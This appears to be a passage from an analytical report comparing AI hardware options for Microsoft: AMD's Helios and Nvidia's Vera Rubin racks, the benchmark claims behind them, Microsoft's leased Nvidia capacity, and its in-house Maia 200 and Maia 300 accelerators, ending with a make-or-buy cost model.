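The larger memory also gives a rack room to keep the context of paused agents, which often have to wait for a search or a program to finish before they resume. SemiAnalysis recorded about three months of its own staff's work with coding agents to build a test called AgentX. The median request had 140,000 tokens of input and only 396 of output. With unlimited storage, a median of 99.2% of the input would already have been processed. For a 140,000-token request, a rack that had kept all of this context would have to process only about 1,100 new tokens.

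An operator can also move waiting conversations out of HBM and into the CPUs' memory, where Nvidia's rack has up to 54 terabytes and AMD's up to 36. Including HBM, the totals are about 75 terabytes for Vera Rubin and 67 for Helios. AMD had planned up to a terabyte of additional memory beside each accelerator but dropped it, which Shan and colleagues attribute to the memory shortage. Because Helios has more HBM but less memory overall, it is better suited to serving many long conversations at once, but not necessarily to storing the most waiting ones.

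### AMD's claim of more tokens per dollar

When it launched Helios, AMD (2026) claimed that the rack delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than "the competitive solution", meaning Vera Rubin NVL72. This metric divides the number of tokens a machine produces in an hour by the cost of running it for that hour. AMD's footnotes show that it measured neither the output nor the cost for this claim.

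AMD based the number of tokens on estimates of how fast both racks would run Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese reasoning model, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. It combined results for low, medium and high speeds per user. It based the cost on hourly prices projected from market conditions, but did not publish those prices or say how much of the 30% came from them. A rack that was 30% faster at the same price would produce that figure, and one that was 10% faster and 15% cheaper would come close.

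Raw speed is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In June AMD had calculated that Helios led by 15% in arithmetic and 6% in memory bandwidth. To reach 30% at equal prices, Helios would have to gain a great deal from its larger memory, for instance by serving more users at once. A lower price is the simpler explanation. Nvidia later cut bandwidth, which may have moved the comparison in AMD's favour, but AMD's estimate depended on assumptions about both companies' hardware and software.

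Microsoft also negotiates its own price for the racks rather than paying the market prices in AMD's projection. Its cost per hour depends on that price, electricity, the building, how many years the rack stays in use and how much of the time it is busy. Without Microsoft's numbers for all of these, AMD's figure cannot show whether Helios is cheaper than Vera Rubin for Azure.

### What the tests show

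In November, AMD reported a measured speed for the MI455X of 21,333 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1, up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). The test was the Offline version of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons. In Offline tests, all the requests are available from the start and nobody is waiting for an answer, so the operator can group them to maximize total speed. The result is therefore useful evidence about work such as processing documents overnight, but less useful for judging a chatbot or a coding agent. AMD also made the comparison itself and did not include price.

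MLCommons had published a full round of inference results in September, but AMD entered a cluster of 512 older MI355X accelerators instead of Helios, as Schilling reported in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), this cluster had the highest DeepSeek-R1 results, while Nvidia's largest systems had 288 GPUs. Nvidia also entered a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack, which was 95% faster than GB300. The round therefore did not compare the two new racks. Software can also change the results quickly. Nvidia had made its machines up to 1.6 times as fast since the previous round through software alone, a larger gain than the lead AMD reported in November.

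More MLPerf results followed on 16 November. Nvidia (2026) presented Vera Rubin as the leader in MLPerf Endpoints, which tests how well systems serve agents. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), also from Nvidia, reported more than ten times the work per watt of the previous generation in this test, and up to twice the performance in training. These comparisons are with Nvidia's own older machines, so they do not show whether Vera Rubin is better than Helios.

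The same is true of the other measurements of Vera Rubin:

- Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, reported in July that engineering samples running DeepSeek-R1 delivered 5.4 times as much per megawatt as GB200, the first of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and five times as much per dollar.
- CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 on the same model, with both racks giving each user the same speed.
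- In Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, the gain over GB300 reaches 30 times per megawatt on SemiAnalysis's AgentX recordings.

The figures vary so widely partly because an operator can choose how to run a rack. Serving many users together produces the most tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next one. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A newer rack looks many times better than an older one at a speed the older one can barely reach, but the difference may be modest at a lower speed. A supplier can compare racks at whichever speed suits its product. A 30% difference between AMD and Nvidia is small compared with these gaps and could easily reverse with a different workload.

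InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, offers a more suitable comparison. It tests hardware from different suppliers on the same models and plots total output against speed per user, so readers can compare hardware at the speed they need. Nvidia had promised results for Vera Rubin, and AMD had committed to submit a full 72-GPU Helios rack in 2026, but SemiAnalysis had neither set of results when it wrote about the project in August. InferenceX results for both racks on long agent conversations would be much better evidence for Microsoft's purpose than AMD's launch claim.

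### The risks of a first design

The peak figures for the MI455X are credible, since they follow from the chip's design. AMD has less evidence that it can build thousands of these racks and keep them running. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that production was increasing slowly and that the connections at the back of the rack were causing reliability problems. They traced part of this to electrical signals weakening between the GPUs and the switches. To compensate, Helios needs more than 550 retimers, chips that restore a signal and send it on, while Nvidia's rack uses none. Retimers add cost, use power, and need adjusting when technicians start up a rack.

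The cables inside the trays are another difficulty. The switch trays alone contain 1,728, and each is a possible point of failure during assembly. Nvidia had trouble with similar cables in GB200 and GB300 and removed them from Vera Rubin's trays. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia announced that change too late for AMD to do the same. AMD reported in November that its customers had brought their first racks online quickly, which shows that the design works. It will take longer to learn how often the racks fail under a full load and how long repairs take.

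AMD's software for using the rack as a single machine was also unfinished. In July, the public versions of the main inference programs could run models on a few MI455X accelerators, and parts of the software for moving stored context between machines were ready. But Shan and colleagues found no working software for spreading a model's experts across many MI455X GPUs. Without it, an operator loses much of the benefit of connecting 72 of them. Large AI developers often write their own inference software, so they may have built this themselves, and AMD's engineers have had several months since July to catch up.

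Microsoft has a particular reason to check reliability. According to Shan and colleagues, it stopped buying AMD's accelerators after the MI300X, skipping the next two models, because Samsung's memory was unreliable and the software was poor. Meta's experience with Helios may not be a good guide for Microsoft. Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's orders are for a version with half the compute silicon and half the memory stacks, intended for recommending content and not for large language models.

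## Microsoft's Nvidia capacity, bought and leased

Microsoft skipped two generations of AMD's accelerators after the MI300X but kept installing Nvidia's new racks. It buys racks for data centres that it controls, and it also rents computing from other operators, which buy the GPUs themselves. Microsoft can choose between Vera Rubin and Helios each time it orders racks, but a lease usually commits it to Nvidia hardware for years.

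### The Nvidia generations in Azure

Azure now runs three generations of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. GB200 and GB300 combine Blackwell-family GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPUs, and Vera Rubin uses newer GPUs and CPUs.

In the latest round of the MLPerf training benchmark, Azure trained DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, on 10,240 GPUs, or about 142 GB200 racks working together. No other entry was as large, according to Salvator (2026), in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*, an article on Nvidia's company blog. Salvator also cites the research firm Signal65, which found that Azure's GB300 racks were more than 10% faster than any other cloud company's entry in an interactive test of DeepSeek-R1. Interactive tests require quick replies to each user, unlike the Offline test that AMD used for the MI455X.

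Microsoft switched on its first Vera Rubin rack in March 2026 to test it, and says it was the first cloud company to do so (Microsoft, 2026). The first production racks reached its data centres in August. ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a Russian report on Nadella's photographs of the delivery, put the weight of a rack at about 1.8 tonnes. The racks are also fragile, so the operator has to prepare both the transport and the building. By 19 November, Azure was offering virtual machines on Vera Rubin in preview, before general release. AMD reported its customers' first Helios racks online in early November, a little over two months after Microsoft received production racks from Nvidia.

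Microsoft builds its largest sites around these machines. In September 2025, Nadella described the newly announced Fairwater campus in Wisconsin as a single cluster of hundreds of thousands of GB200 GPUs. Epoch AI expects 2.3 gigawatts there in 2028, enough for more than 900,000 Rubin GPUs at the 2,500 watts each that Nvidia's specifications imply. That figure indicates the scale of the site but doesn't estimate Microsoft's orders, because the company will probably fill the campus with several generations of GPUs and perhaps other companies' chips.

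Microsoft does not publish how many Nvidia GPUs it owns or how many it has ordered.

### The main leases

More is known about the leased capacity, because the operators are much smaller than Microsoft and have to show investors that they have customers. Many of them are neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, and some depend heavily on Microsoft. Microsoft accounted for about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to estimates published by Bloomberg in March and cited by 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Microsoft and Meta together accounted for about half of the Dutch company Nebius's revenue.

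The table lists the main contracts with a published size or value. Most are with Nscale, a British company founded in 2024. The Nscale figures come mainly from its own announcements, Nscale (2025) and Nscale (2026). The price of the first Norwegian contract comes from Modern Power Systems, and the price of the Texan and Portuguese capacity comes from TheEnergyMag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site* (2025).

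| Operator and site | Announced | Nvidia chips | Power | Value | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey | September 2025 | Number not disclosed | Not disclosed | $17.4 billion through 2031 | 2025 |
| Nscale and Aker, Narvik, Norway | September 2025 | About 52,000 GB300 | Part of a 230 MW campus | About $6.2 billion over five years | 2026 |
| Nscale, Loughton, England | September 2025 | About 23,000 GB300 | 50 MW | Not disclosed | Early 2027; Microsoft has withdrawn |
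| Nscale, Texas | October 2025 | About 104,000 GB300 | About 240 MW | Up to $14 billion, including Portugal | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Nscale, Sines, Portugal | October 2025 | About 12,600 GB300 | Not disclosed | Included in the Texas figure | First quarter of 2026 |
| IREN, Texas | November 2025 | GB300, number not disclosed | 200 MW | $9.7 billion over five years | 2026 |
| Nscale, Narvik expansion | April 2026 | More than 30,000 Rubin | Part of the same 230 MW campus | Not disclosed | 2027 |

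Excluding Loughton, the Nscale contracts in the table cover about 199,000 GPUs, or nearly 2,800 racks. Nscale applied in September to list its shares in New York, and its filing put Microsoft's payments at up to $43.8 billion through December 2033, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). The prices in the table account for only about $20 billion of this. The rest must come from Loughton, the Narvik expansion and any contracts Nscale did not announce separately.

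Very little of this capacity was running by the end of August. Nscale had signed contracts worth $103.4 billion across all its customers, but only $2.6 billion of that was for active contracts. Even if those were all Microsoft's, they would be about 6% of what Microsoft has agreed to pay Nscale. Microsoft's leased Nvidia capacity should therefore grow considerably in 2027 without any new agreement if Nscale delivers, which is not certain. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, cites reports of cooling leaks, regulatory problems and a fire at one of its Norwegian sites.

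Other operators are still buying Nvidia chips on Microsoft's behalf. In August 2026 the American company Lambda borrowed about $1 billion for chips that Microsoft will lease, according to *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Why Microsoft leases

Microsoft is short of capacity now, and a new data centre takes years to plan, connect to the grid and build. The company has restricted new Azure subscriptions in parts of the United States and Europe, and some customers have signed with competitors, according to 新浪网's *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍* (2026). Microsoft also paused some of its leasing for much of 2025, according to the same report, so part of the recent leasing rush may be an attempt to catch up.

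The operators' main attraction is often their electricity supply. Nscale grew out of a cryptocurrency-mining company, a business that also requires cheap power and buildings full of machines. It had already secured a grid connection and renewable electricity at Narvik. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had been in talks to use the campus but did not reach an agreement with Nscale, and that Microsoft took the capacity instead. Microsoft probably could not have obtained a site, a grid connection and 30,000 GPUs for 2027 if it had started from scratch that spring.

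Grid officials told Nscale that they could not supply enough power for its planned Loughton data center until the 2030s, and in October Microsoft ended its agreement to rent there. *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft declined to comment and that Reuters did not identify a reason. The lack of power is still the most likely explanation, since GB300 racks that began running in the 2030s would be several generations old. Nscale now has to find another source of electricity or another use for the site.

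Leases are also shorter than the life of the buildings. Microsoft now assumes that its own data centres last 25 years, but the first Narvik contract runs for five. In Texas, Nscale rents the site from Ionic Digital for ten years, while Nscale's contracts with Microsoft end by December 2033. Nscale bears the risk that nobody will pay a good price for the site after that. The operator also usually borrows to buy the GPUs, as Lambda did, although the lender relies on Microsoft's promise to pay.

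Long leases have been cheap compared with short ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter, calculated what customers pay per megawatt per year:

- about $40 million at CoreWeave for three to six months
- more than $20 million at IREN for three years
- $13.45 million on average at Nscale for long contracts
- $9.7 million at IREN for Microsoft's five-year contract

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates that AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion per gigawatt to build, or $50 million per megawatt. Spread over five years, that is $10 million per megawatt a year, slightly more than Microsoft pays IREN. Microsoft therefore pays about what it would cost to build the same capacity and write it off in five years, but it does not own the building at the end. Contract length does not explain the whole difference in price. Nvidia has a five-year contract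 with IREN at about $18 million per megawatt a year, nearly twice Microsoft's price, so Microsoft may have signed at a good time or negotiated better terms.

### How leases limit the choice of chip

Some of Microsoft's leases are for buildings only, where it installs its own racks and can choose between Nvidia, AMD and its own Maia chips if the power and cooling are suitable. Its commitments for leases that have not yet begun rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion in the three months to 30 June 2026, the largest quarterly increase in its history, according to 新浪网. Microsoft's filing describes these leases as mainly for data centres and does not break them down by chip type. Some of the $329.1 billion will go to operators of Nvidia GPUs, but an unknown and possibly much larger part will pay for buildings where Microsoft could install Helios.

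Microsoft has much less choice of hardware when it leases computing capacity. All the contracts in the table are for Nvidia hardware, and most of Nscale's specify the generation. The operator orders the GPUs and designs the power supply, cooling and network to suit them. Microsoft could not ask for AMD accelerators halfway through without paying for much of that work again.

Operators also have financial reasons to prefer Nvidia. Nscale arranged about $3 billion in secured loans in August to install GPUs at two American sites, including the one in Texas, according to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Lenders want hardware that other customers would rent if the first left, and most AI software already runs on Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia also owns shares in Nscale, supports about $860 million of its lease obligations and took part in its latest $3.1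 billion financing, as 李 reports. Nscale would have to weigh all this before offering Microsoft a site filled with Helios racks. Oracle, which has ordered 50,000 AMD accelerators and has also leased capacity to Microsoft, has fewer reasons to hesitate, so Microsoft could in principle lease AMD hardware.

Nscale describes its long-term contracts as take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for available capacity whether or not it uses it. If Microsoft moved a model from leased GB300 GPUs to its own Helios racks, it would pay for the new racks and still owe rent on the GPUs, which cost almost nothing extra to use during the lease. Until the leases end, AMD can compete for Microsoft's growth but cannot easily take over work that already runs on leased GPUs. The five-year contracts that began in 2026 end in about 2031.

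Microsoft can choose again when a contract ends or an operator offers more capacity. In November, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was winding down a 2023 agreement with Oracle for Nvidia hardware that is now outdated. According to ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026), Oracle had provided the hardware for Bing's AI assistant, and Microsoft's newer agreements with Oracle will probably continue. The age of the GPUs is enough to explain the decision, so it does not indicate a preference for AMD.

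Microsoft has also not taken a further 700 megawatts of capacity in Texas, nearly three times the size of the first stage. Nscale announced in 2025 that Microsoft had an option on this capacity from late 2027. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had turned it down months before Nscale's September filing. On 5 November 2026, however, Nscale corrected its 2025 announcement and withdrew the statement that Microsoft had held the option. Microsoft may have found a better site or price elsewhere, since it was adding leases at a record rate that year.

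### The agreement with Nvidia and Anthropic

Some Azure customers also prefer Nvidia. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced an agreement under which Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure and contracting for up to one gigawatt more, according to Anthropic (2025). Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic buys $30 billion of Azure cloud capability*.

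The announcement described Claude on Azure as "powered by NVIDIA", and TechRadar identified the systems as Grace Blackwell (the family that includes GB200 and GB300) and Vera Rubin. Microsoft therefore had to obtain more Nvidia hardware as Anthropic's use of Azure grew. Huang estimated that the extra gigawatt alone would cost about $50 billion to build. Part of the money also returns to Nvidia: Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft buys or leases Nvidia GPUs to provide it.

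The engineering part of the agreement could last longer than the purchases. Nvidia and Anthropic agreed to adapt Anthropic's models to Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia's future designs to Anthropic's needs. A model tuned for one supplier's chips usually runs less efficiently on another's until engineers repeat the work. Nvidia racks are therefore more valuable to Azure than their specifications alone suggest, because they would serve one of its largest customers best.

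The connection has since weakened. Anthropic's July 2026 agreement with AMD gives it a reason to do the same tuning for the MI455X, and it could then run its models on Microsoft's Helios racks too. Anthropic's latest commitment to buy computing from Microsoft lasts until May 2033, long enough for several generations of hardware. A large Anthropic order, which meant more Nvidia racks for Azure in 2025, could mean a mixture of Nvidia and AMD racks by 2028.

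### Nvidia purchases since July 2026

On the July earnings call, nine days after the AMD announcement, Nadella said Azure would be among the first clouds to install both AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to the Serbian report *Microsoft bira i AMD Helios i NVIDIA Vera Rubin za Azure* (2026). The production Vera Rubin racks arrived in August.

In November, Microsoft and Nvidia announced more joint work at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. They are developing ways to protect customers' data while a whole rack processes it, and to get more computing out of a site's power supply. Microsoft is also using a smaller Nvidia GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, for Bing's search models. Salvator gave no number of racks or order value for any of this. Since July, the two companies have announced deliveries and products, but no new order of a stated size.

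Nvidia's deliveries are weak evidence of how Microsoft responded to the AMD deal. On the day of the announcement, Morgan (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* that AMD and Nvidia had long since sold every GPU they could make for the rest of 2026. The Vera Rubin racks that reached Microsoft in August must therefore come from earlier orders. If Microsoft had decided in July to buy less from Nvidia, the effect would not appear in deliveries until 2027.

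Spending is better evidence that purchases kept growing in the short term. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets rose by about $7 billion from the quarter before the deal to the quarter after it. AMD had barely begun to ship Helios racks by then, so they can explain only a small part of the increase. CPUs, Maia chips and higher memory prices explain some of the rest. Nvidia purchases probably rose too, but Microsoft does not report them separately.

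The known reductions are small by comparison. Loughton would have had about 23,000 GPUs, while the Narvik expansion alone adds more than 30,000. Other customers may take what Microsoft gives up. In August, Anthropic signed a $44.6 billion lease with Nscale for a site in West Virginia, and the Chinese outlet that published LI's article ran a headline that month describing Anthropic's new campus as one that Microsoft had left.

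Morgan guessed that Microsoft's Helios order was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion and covered hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Neither company has confirmed this. Even $10 billion would be less than a quarter of what Microsoft may pay Nscale, though the Nscale figure also covers buildings, electricity and operation for several years.

From 2027, Microsoft could buy more from Nvidia even as Nvidia's share of Microsoft's capacity falls. Microsoft plans to expand its data centres from about 12 gigawatts to more than 38 by 2032, according to 新浪网. If Nvidia hardware filled only half of the added 26 gigawatts, it would account for 13 gigawatts, more than all of Microsoft's data centres use today.

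## Microsoft's own Maia chips

Microsoft also designs its own accelerators, the Maia chips, and pays a factory to make them. On 12 October 2026, twelve weeks after the Helios agreement, it announced that Maia would become the main system for running AI models in its own products. It plans to install several gigawatts of Maia hardware, starting in 2027. Neither AMD nor Microsoft has published a comparable figure for Helios, so Maia may turn out to be the larger alternative to Nvidia.

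### Maia 100 and its late successor

Microsoft unveiled Maia 100 in November 2023 alongside Cobalt, a CPU it also designed. It intended Maia 100 to run Copilot and the OpenAI models it sells through Azure, and to train models, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. Six months later it was also running Copilot and GPT-4 on AMD's MI300X, so Maia 100 evidently did not supply enough capacity.

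The next chip, Maia 200, was codenamed Braga. Microsoft planned to release it in 2025 but fell far behind schedule, according to the hardware site 3DTested, and announced it on 26 January 2026. 3DTested suggests that on the original schedule it might have come out before the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 racks. Microsoft announced Maia 200 two years and two months after its previous AI chip, about twice as long as Nvidia takes between generations, though Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches Maia 200 as custom AI silicon accelerates*, described an "almost 3 year break" between Microsoft's AI chips.

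### How Maia 200 works

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Maia 200 on its 3-nanometre manufacturing process. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the chip has more than 140 billion transistors, performs more than 10 petaflops at FP4 and uses up to 750 watts. It has 216 gigabytes of HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, which it reads at 7 terabytes a second. The weights of LLaMA-3 70B take up 35 gigabytes at four bits each, so one Maia 200 could read them in 5 milliseconds and produce at most 200 tokens a second for a single user.

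Microsoft designed the chip's arithmetic for inference. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) reports that the chip is eight times as fast at FP4 as at BF16, a 16-bit format often used in training. Its 16-bit speed is only about 1.3 petaflops. Microsoft's own model developers do use Maia 200 to improve their models, but they use it to generate synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, both of which involve running a model many times and collecting its output.

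The chip also has 272 megabytes of SRAM, a much faster memory that sits among the arithmetic units. On Maia 200, the program controls what stays in this memory, whereas the 192-megabyte cache on AMD's MI455X selects what to keep automatically. For example, during attention, the step of inference that compares each new token with the earlier ones, the program can hold intermediate results in SRAM instead of writing them to HBM and reading them back. This saves time and power and makes the chip's speed more predictable. But Microsoft's engineers and software tools have to plan these data movements for every model the company wants to run fast.

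Each tray holds four accelerators with direct links to one another. All other traffic goes through standard Ethernet switches, which several companies sell. Microsoft's own protocol for this traffic spreads the parts of each message over several routes to avoid congestion. One network can connect up to 6,144 accelerators. Each chip has a built-in network controller, which replaces the separate network cards that a Helios rack needs.

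Maia 200 has no separate scale-out network. Dighe and Levin argue that inference doesn't need one because accelerators exchange less data at once than in training. This saves Microsoft the cost and power of a second network, but a Maia 200 cluster could not easily replace a large Nvidia training cluster. The racks follow the same mechanical and power standards as Azure's GPU racks and work with air or liquid cooling, so Microsoft can install them in older buildings too.

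### The October 2026 plan

By October, Microsoft had installed Maia 200 in the United States, Europe and Australia. The chip was running models from OpenAI, Microsoft's own MAI models and leading open models, according to *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026) described Maia 200's Copilot work as "limited". Guthrie said GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, and Foundry would follow by the end of 2026, according to *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (McCallion, 2026). Microsoft had named Foundry as a use for the chip in January, so moving it to Maia will have taken most of a year.

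The large expansion depends on the next chip, Maia 300, which goes into production in 2027. Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026) reported that Microsoft could install more than a million of them that year for its internal AI services. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) gives the maximum power of a 96-chip rack as 167 kilowatts. A million chips would fill about 10,400 racks and draw up to 1.7 gigawatts, not counting cooling outside the racks. That is about a seventh of the roughly 12 gigawatts that all of Microsoft's data centres use today. A million chips is also five times the number of accelerators Microsoft has arranged to rent from Nscale in its announced contracts.

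Reuters qualified the number with "potentially", and Microsoft has not publicly committed to it. A million chips would need eight million stacks of HBM4, but Nvidia and AMD are competing for the same memory and forecasters expect a shortage. TSMC would also have to make the processors on one of its newest production lines. Microsoft can avoid Nvidia's prices by designing its own chip, but it still depends on other companies for manufacturing and memory.

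The aim of making Maia the main system covers only inference for Microsoft's own products and services, not training or the machines that Azure customers rent. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft expects to reach this goal over time. Microsoft has not published a date. Peddie notes that it also has not said what share of its AI work Maia will carry, whether in requests, computing power or money. "Main" could mean just over half of Microsoft's own inference or nearly all of it.

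Microsoft named no outside customers for Maia in October. When it launched Maia 200, it invited developers, start-ups and academics to try the programming tools, but Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) said it was unclear when Azure customers could use the servers. Businesses will use Maia indirectly once Foundry runs on it, because they pay for a model's answers and Microsoft chooses the hardware. This is much easier than persuading customers to rent a new chip and adapt their software to it. Amazon and Google have gone further by supplying their chips to outside AI developers.

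### The Maia 300 rack

Maia 300 has four computing chiplets, small chips that work together as one processor. TSMC makes them on its 2-nanometre process. Eight stacks of HBM4 memory surround the chiplets. Each chiplet can access the nearest stacks fastest, so the software places data near the chiplet that will use it where possible.

Maia 300 has about 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of Maia 200, but Peddie reports an increase of only up to 36% in computing speed. The table compares full racks, and a Maia 300 rack holds twice as many accelerators as a Maia 200 rack. The Maia totals are calculated from single-chip figures, assuming that the 36% applies to each chip's FP4 speed.

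| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators per rack | 48 | 96 | 72 | 72 |
| HBM per accelerator | 216 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| HBM bandwidth per accelerator | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 19.4 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| HBM per rack | 10.4 TB | 27.6 TB | 20.7 TB | 31.1 TB |
| HBM bandwidth per rack | 336 TB/s | 1,730 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 1,680 TB/s |
| FP4 per rack | 480 petaflops | About 1,300 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops | 2,900 petaflops |

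Deutscher wrote that Maia 300 had about 20% less memory bandwidth than Rubin. Nvidia has since lowered its bandwidth figure for Rubin, which narrows the gap to about 7%. Because Microsoft puts more accelerators in a rack, a Maia 300 rack has more memory bandwidth than either of the other racks, but only about half the arithmetic speed.

This balance suits decode, where memory bandwidth is usually the limit. With weights stored at half a byte each, Maia 300 needs only about 190 multiplications and 190 additions per weight read to keep its arithmetic units busy. Helios and Vera Rubin need more than 400 of each. A Maia 300 rack would therefore need fewer simultaneous users to use its hardware fully, but it would process long prompts more slowly.

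One Ethernet network carries traffic both inside the rack and between racks, and software can change how its bandwidth is split between the two. The network can join 128 racks, or 12,288 accelerators, into what Microsoft calls a superpod, which would draw up to about 21 megawatts. In Helios, by contrast, the network between racks is about nine times slower per GPU than the one inside the rack.

Microsoft can run prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators and pass the stored context between them over this network. A service that reads long documents would get more accelerators for prefill, while a chat service would get more for decode. If hardware fails, the scheduling software can use spare accelerators in another rack of the superpod.

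The chip can also store numbers in fewer than three bits and convert them to a larger format for calculations. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) explains that smaller formats let the system hold larger models and more conversations within the same power limit. Fewer bits also make the weights less exact, so engineers have to check that a model's answers are still good enough.

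### Microsoft's performance claims

Microsoft has published five main comparisons for the two chips.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Maia 200 has 30% better performance per dollar | The latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet in January 2026 |
| Maia 200 produces up to 1.7 times as many tokens per watt | Leading GPU systems, for AI features in Teams, Copilot and Cowork |
| Maia 300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt | Leading GPU-based systems |
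| Maia 300 produces up to 7 times as many tokens per rack | A Maia 200 rack, with half as many accelerators |
| Maia 300 has more than 2.5 times the performance per watt | Maia 200 |

The 40% claim has attracted the most attention, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reported that practitioners had questioned it. Deutscher thinks that "leading GPU-based systems" probably means Nvidia's, but the generation matters. Nvidia's GB300 GPUs read their memory at 8 terabytes a second, less than half as fast as Maia 300. For a chip that arrives in 2027, a 40% lead would be unimpressive over GB300 but a considerable achievement over Vera Rubin.

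Microsoft's other figures suggest that it compared Maia 300 with a newer GPU than the one it used for Maia 200. If Maia 200 produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as a GPU, and Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, then Maia 300 should be more than four times as efficient as that GPU, but Microsoft claims only a 1.4-fold advantage for Maia 300. Either the GPU in the Maia 300 comparison must be about three times as efficient as the one in the Maia 200 comparison, or the workloads must be very different. Both may be true, since the 1.7 figure applies to a few features that Microsoft selected.

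A 40% lead over Vera Rubin is plausible for decode. Nvidia's specifications imply 180 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, including their share of the site's cooling, while Maia 300's rack draws up to 167 kilowatts without that cooling. By those figures, Maia 300 has about 33% more memory bandwidth per kilowatt. If cooling and other overheads added 20% to its power, the lead would shrink to about 11%, and Microsoft would need better software or smaller number formats to reach 40%. Maia 300 would probably be behind in prefill because its arithmetic is much slower.

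The sevenfold increase per rack is also larger than the hardware gains alone. Doubling the number of accelerators and raising the bandwidth of each gives about 5.1 times the bandwidth per rack, while arithmetic speed and memory capacity increase only about 2.7-fold. Storing weights in three bits instead of four would let the rack read a third more of them each second, bringing the increase in decode speed to almost sevenfold. If Microsoft's estimate relies on this, part of the gain comes from making the weights less exact. Either way, Peddie calculates that the gain per chip is only about 3.5-fold.

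Outsiders can do little to check these figures. Maia 300 is not yet in production, so Microsoft's numbers for it are projections. Microsoft has measured Maia 200, but a tester would need access to the servers and to Microsoft's costs to confirm its performance per dollar. The best evidence in Maia's favour is that Microsoft already uses the chip for its own products and plans to build many more, since it would lose money by replacing efficient GPUs with an inferior chip. This is weaker than a benchmark, because Microsoft might accept a somewhat worse chip to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

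### Whether to make or buy

Microsoft has to spend heavily on engineers, design software, test chips and programming tools before it can use any of its own accelerators. After that, each chip should cost much less than a GPU because a GPU's price includes the supplier's profit and a share of its design costs.

Let F be the cost of the design, c the cost of making one Maia chip, p the price of one GPU from a supplier, and r the output of a Maia chip relative to that GPU. N Maia chips cost F + cN. To get the same output, Microsoft would have to buy rN GPUs for rpN. The two costs are equal when

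N = F / (rp − c)

rp is what Microsoft would pay a supplier for as much output as one Maia chip provides, so Microsoft saves rp − c on each chip it makes. If rp is less than c, Microsoft loses money no matter how many chips it makes.

Microsoft does not publish any of these values. As an illustration, suppose F is $1.5 billion, c is $12,000, p is $40,000 and r is 0.6. Buying the computing output of one Maia chip from a supplier would cost $24,000, so Microsoft would save $12,000 per chip and recover the design cost after 125,000 chips, which would do the work of 75,000 GPUs.

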